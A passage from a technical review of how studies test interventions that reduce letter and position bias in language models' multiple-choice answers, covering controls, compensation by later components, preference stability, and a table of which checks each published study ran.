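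Published bias measures have the same weakness. The divergence that Choi and colleagues use is zero whenever a model picks each letter as often as that letter is right, so a model guessing at random on a balanced test would also score zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention could remove nearly all label sensitivity by making accuracy equally poor with every set of labels. Measures can also disagree. When Choi and colleagues added "I don't know" to Bloomz's options on ARC-Challenge, their divergence fell from 0.283 to 0.147, but the standard deviation of accuracy across letters divided by average accuracy rose from 0.461 to 0.590.

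### A test protocol

Each check below catches a failure that a lower bias score could hide.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Put the right answer in every position, including the favoured one | The intervention only penalises the favoured option |
| Measure the content effect on each question before and after | The intervention weakens or reverses preferences based on content |
| Apply the same intervention to random components | Any damage of that size would reduce the bias |
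| Use labels, orders and wordings that the researchers did not use to design the intervention | The intervention works for only one kind of prompt |
| Test unrelated abilities | The edited components also do other work |
| Vary the strength of the intervention and remeasure other components | Other components compensate for the change |

The same edit can raise or lower accuracy depending on where the right answers are placed. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of four-option questions and answers "A" to the rest, and an edit stops it from ever answering "A". If "A" is never the right answer, as in the test that Li and Gao used for GPT-2, accuracy rises from 50 to 66.7 per cent, because the model now guesses among the other three letters on the questions it used to get wrong. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, accuracy falls from 62.5 to 50 per cent, because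 the model now misses every question whose right answer is "A".

The content effect $c$ is better estimated for each question, from all four prompts, than averaged over questions, because preferences for opposite options cancel out in the average. The values after the intervention can then be plotted against the values before it. A slope near 1 means that the intervention preserved the preferences, while a slope of 0.1 would reveal the blunt ablation. If the estimates come from sampled choices, noise in the earlier values will flatten the slope even when nothing has changed. Measuring the unmodified model twice shows how much flattening to expect.

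Removing random components is a necessary control, but it cannot show whether a suspected head carries both content and bias. A stricter comparison would remove heads chosen for their role in the task, as Nam and colleagues did when they tested causal head gating. For selection bias, a useful control would be to remove heads that contribute as much to the content effect as the suspected heads but do not push the model toward any position or letter. If removing them closes the gap just as well, the intervention probably works by weakening the content effect.

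Corrections to the output also need a control, and Ok and colleagues ran one for PriDe. The correction, which divides by the model's estimated preference for each letter, spread unstable answers more evenly across the letters. Assigning the same estimates to the wrong letters made the spread less even, so the improvement depended on using the right estimate for each letter.

Nam and colleagues found that 52.6 per cent of heads helped with mathematics, compared with 27.4 per cent for commonsense questions and 25.6 per cent for syntax. A mathematics test is therefore more likely than the other two to show whether removing heads has damaged unrelated abilities.

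### New labels, orders and wordings

A repair may work less well on rearrangements other than those used to develop it. Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer consistently when labels and positions moved together. They then tested it on that change, on changes to the labels alone, and on changes to the order alone, with each option keeping its label. On PreferenceBench, a test of judging between answers, consistency was 87.2 per cent when both changed together, 62.8 per cent when only the labels changed and 66.9 per cent when only the order changed.

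The lower scores suggest that the model learned to handle the familiar rearrangement better than the others. Some of the difference could come from the unusual lists, in which labels no longer run in order. Comparing the model with its untrained version in all three conditions would show how much each type of consistency improved. The pattern also varies by task. On JudgeBench, another test of judging, consistency was 79.0 per cent when only the labels changed but 45.5 per cent when only the order changed, so a test that varied only the labels would have missed the larger inconsistency.

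Heads that select the answer can also fail when the labels or options change. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested the best heads in Llama-2-7B with different label symbols and extra options such as "I don't know". The four best heads on the original test became less accurate, while head 0 in layer 12 stayed stable. In newer Llama models, more heads stayed stable as the number of options grew. An intervention that relies on one of the less stable heads may therefore stop working when the list changes, even if it removed all the bias from ordinary A-to-D lists.

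*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) found a similar limit for bias that leads to disparate outcomes in a model's decisions. Pruning neurons for one prompt reduced the measured disparity to nearly zero (0.07 on a standardised scale), but pruning meant to work more generally removed only part of it. The paper concludes that no universal "bias neuron" causes the disparities. Option preferences could be simpler, since one letter preference can affect many questions, but this result is a reason to test a repair on prompts that differ substantially from those used to find it.

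### Compensation after ablation

Later components may compensate for an ablation by restoring part of the lost effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this in a model recalling facts. After the researchers disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of its training text. It replaced each head's output with one from another input and focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head mattered most. Compensation was common for heads in later layers, but removing a head usually still changed the output slightly.

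*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) attributes these results to components that were already opposing the removed one and have less to oppose once its signal disappears. This explanation is simpler than assuming that the model has backup components that switch on when something fails. Suppose a neuron adds 1.0 to the log-odds of "A" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.3. Removing the first neuron also removes the response, so the preference for "A" falls by only 0.7.

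The researchers tested this on pairs of true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that did much of the work of telling true statements from false ones. Giving these neurons the values they take on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57 per cent. The researchers then varied these neurons gradually and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. They describe the result with the line

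$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $E$ is the component's contribution, "own" is the part that does not depend on the varied neurons, and $\gamma$ shows how strongly the component responds to them. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal values, at 0 their signal does not distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have the values for the opposite statement. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a *counterweight*. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well.

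The same scale shows why setting a component to zero can be a drastic change. If $v$ is the new value, $m$ the midpoint between the component's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one, then

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Then $m = 2.5$ and $\Delta = -1$, so setting the neuron to zero during the true statement gives $\lambda = -5$. This goes well beyond removing the distinction and pushes the neuron far past its value on the false statement. Replacing the output with an average comes closer to $\lambda = 0$ overall, but can still be a large change for pairs whose values differ only slightly.

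The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one true-or-false task. There is also evidence from a GPT-2 task, where seven of the ten heads tested followed the line and all seven were counterweights. None of these studies tested selection bias. A constant push towards "A" may behave differently, because it is the same across matched prompts and so provides no contrast from which to calculate $\lambda$.

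Compensation by later components does not invalidate a repair if researchers measure the bias in the whole edited model, since that measurement includes those components' responses. But it makes the removed head's own contribution harder to judge. Repeating the intervention at a quarter, a half and three quarters of full strength can help show whether the edit is selective. If the position effect falls steadily while the content effect stays level, it probably is. If the content effect drops sharply only near full strength, the full edit may be giving later layers values too far from those they normally receive.

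Compensation can also hide damage to content-driven choices. Nam and colleagues found that models contain several sets of heads with little overlap, each able to perform a task on its own. After an ablation, a second set might keep the answers correct on the test prompts but work less well on others. The test with new prompts therefore has to be run on the edited model, even if the original model has already passed it.

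### Questions without a right answer

When a question asks for a preference, accuracy cannot show whether content still matters, so the model's choices after the intervention have to be compared with its choices before it. If the content effect was originally larger than the position and label effects combined, the model chose the same option in all four prompts, and a good intervention should preserve that choice. If the content effect was close to zero, even a harmless edit may reverse the model's choice.

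Yin and colleagues' distinction between robust preferences, fragile preferences and indifference makes this standard more precise:

- A robust preference should stay robust and keep its direction.
- A fragile preference should keep its direction and may become robust. In the worked example, the unmodified model prefers X but changes its top answer with the order. The selective ablation makes the preference robust, and the blunt ablation leaves it fragile.
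- Indifference should mostly remain indifference. If an intervention creates strong preferences between options that the model previously treated alike, it has probably added an influence of its own.

The threshold for a near-tie should come from the unmodified model. If harmless rewording shifts its content effect by up to 0.3 in log-odds, an effect of 0.2 is too small to judge, but a drop from 2 to −0.5 after the intervention is clear evidence of harm.

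A preference that survives the intervention may still rest on the wrong content. In tests with CVs, Yin and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured certain applicants' names. They suggest that such preferences competed with position, which partly explains why Haiku and Llama 3 8B showed weaker position bias in these tests. The four-prompt design treats a preference for a name as a preference for content because it follows the applicant when the order and labels change. Swapping the names between the CVs would separate it from a preference for the applicant's qualifications.

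### Agreement between formats

Researchers can also compare the edited model's choices with its answers in a format without labels. They could remove the letters, ask the model to write out the option it prefers, or ask about each option in a separate prompt. Written answers don't require a letter, but position can still influence them if the options appear in a list. Separate prompts avoid that problem but may introduce another if the model has to choose a rating from an ordered scale.

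Changing the answer format can raise or lower a model's score. In Choi and colleagues' tests with written replies, Mistral lost 9.0 points on CommonsenseQA, in addition to its drop on ARC-Challenge, but gained 1.0 on MMLU-Redux. The researchers matched each reply to the option that shared the most words with it, which can go wrong when a model paraphrases an option or gives only a letter. Disagreement between formats may therefore come from how researchers read the answers, and does not by itself show that an intervention failed.

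Agreement between formats also has to be compared with a baseline. If a model chooses X 80 per cent of the time in each format and the choices are otherwise unrelated, the two formats will agree 68 per cent of the time. Agreement above that level is evidence of a shared influence, but the influence could be a preference for a name or for the first item in both lists.

A model may also choose consistently for a reason other than the one the researcher is testing. Davidson and colleagues asked ten models to pick out their own answers from pairs. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead asked which answer the models preferred, the overall pattern hardly changed. The models seem to have picked the answer they judged better in both tests, so the results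 are evidence of a stable preference but not that the models can recognise their own writing.

On questions with a right answer, a model can be stable because it repeats the same error, as often happened with the reversal product. Ok and colleagues found that in about nine out of ten cases where a model newly settled on one wrong option, that option had already been its most frequent choice, so the method had mostly made existing errors consistent. Measuring accuracy can reveal these errors on an exam, but preference questions have no answer key.

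A probe like the one Wong and colleagues used to read correctness at the line breaks could help locate a failure inside the model. If an intervention lowers accuracy but the probe still ranks the right option highest, the damage is probably in a later step, such as linking the option to its letter. If the probe's ranking also changes, the intervention may have altered how the model evaluates the options. Researchers would first need to check the probe on the edited model, because an edit can change how a vector encodes information without removing that information.

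### Which checks have researchers run?

The table applies the protocol to three edits inside models and two corrections to their output. A dash means the study's main text does not report the check.

| Intervention and study | Right answer in every position | Content before and after | Control | New conditions | Unrelated abilities | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 neuron edit, Li and Gao | No, "A" was never right | No, the edit adds the right letter | – | New questions | Yes, with some damage | – |
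| Zeroing 32 heads and CEDE, Yang and colleagues | Ordinary answer keys | Accuracy only | – | A worked example for CEDE; no new labels | – | – |
| Bias Node Pruning, Choi and colleagues | Ordinary answer keys | Accuracy only | – | Bias vectors from other datasets | – | Not needed |
| PriDe, as tested by Ok and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy and changed answers | Yes, preferences assigned to the wrong letters | New questions | Not needed | Not needed |
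| Reversal product, as tested by Ok and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy and changed answers | – | New questions | Not needed | Not needed |

Bias Node Pruning edits the model's last step, so no later component can compensate for the change. It still needs a test of unrelated abilities, because the deleted rows affect every token's score. PriDe and the reversal product leave the model unchanged, and developers can apply them only to multiple-choice questions.

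Other studies ran some of the missing checks. Mukherjee and Sitaram used random attention heads as a control and tested on new benchmarks. Fein and colleagues placed the right answer in every position and tested a broader ability.

Yang and colleagues could easily add a control to CEDE by applying the same amplification to 32 other heads from the middle and later layers. They could then test both versions on labels that they did not use to estimate the averages. If they also rotated the options, the comparison would show whether amplifying the chosen heads improves the model's use of content, or whether amplifying almost any group of heads has a similar effect.
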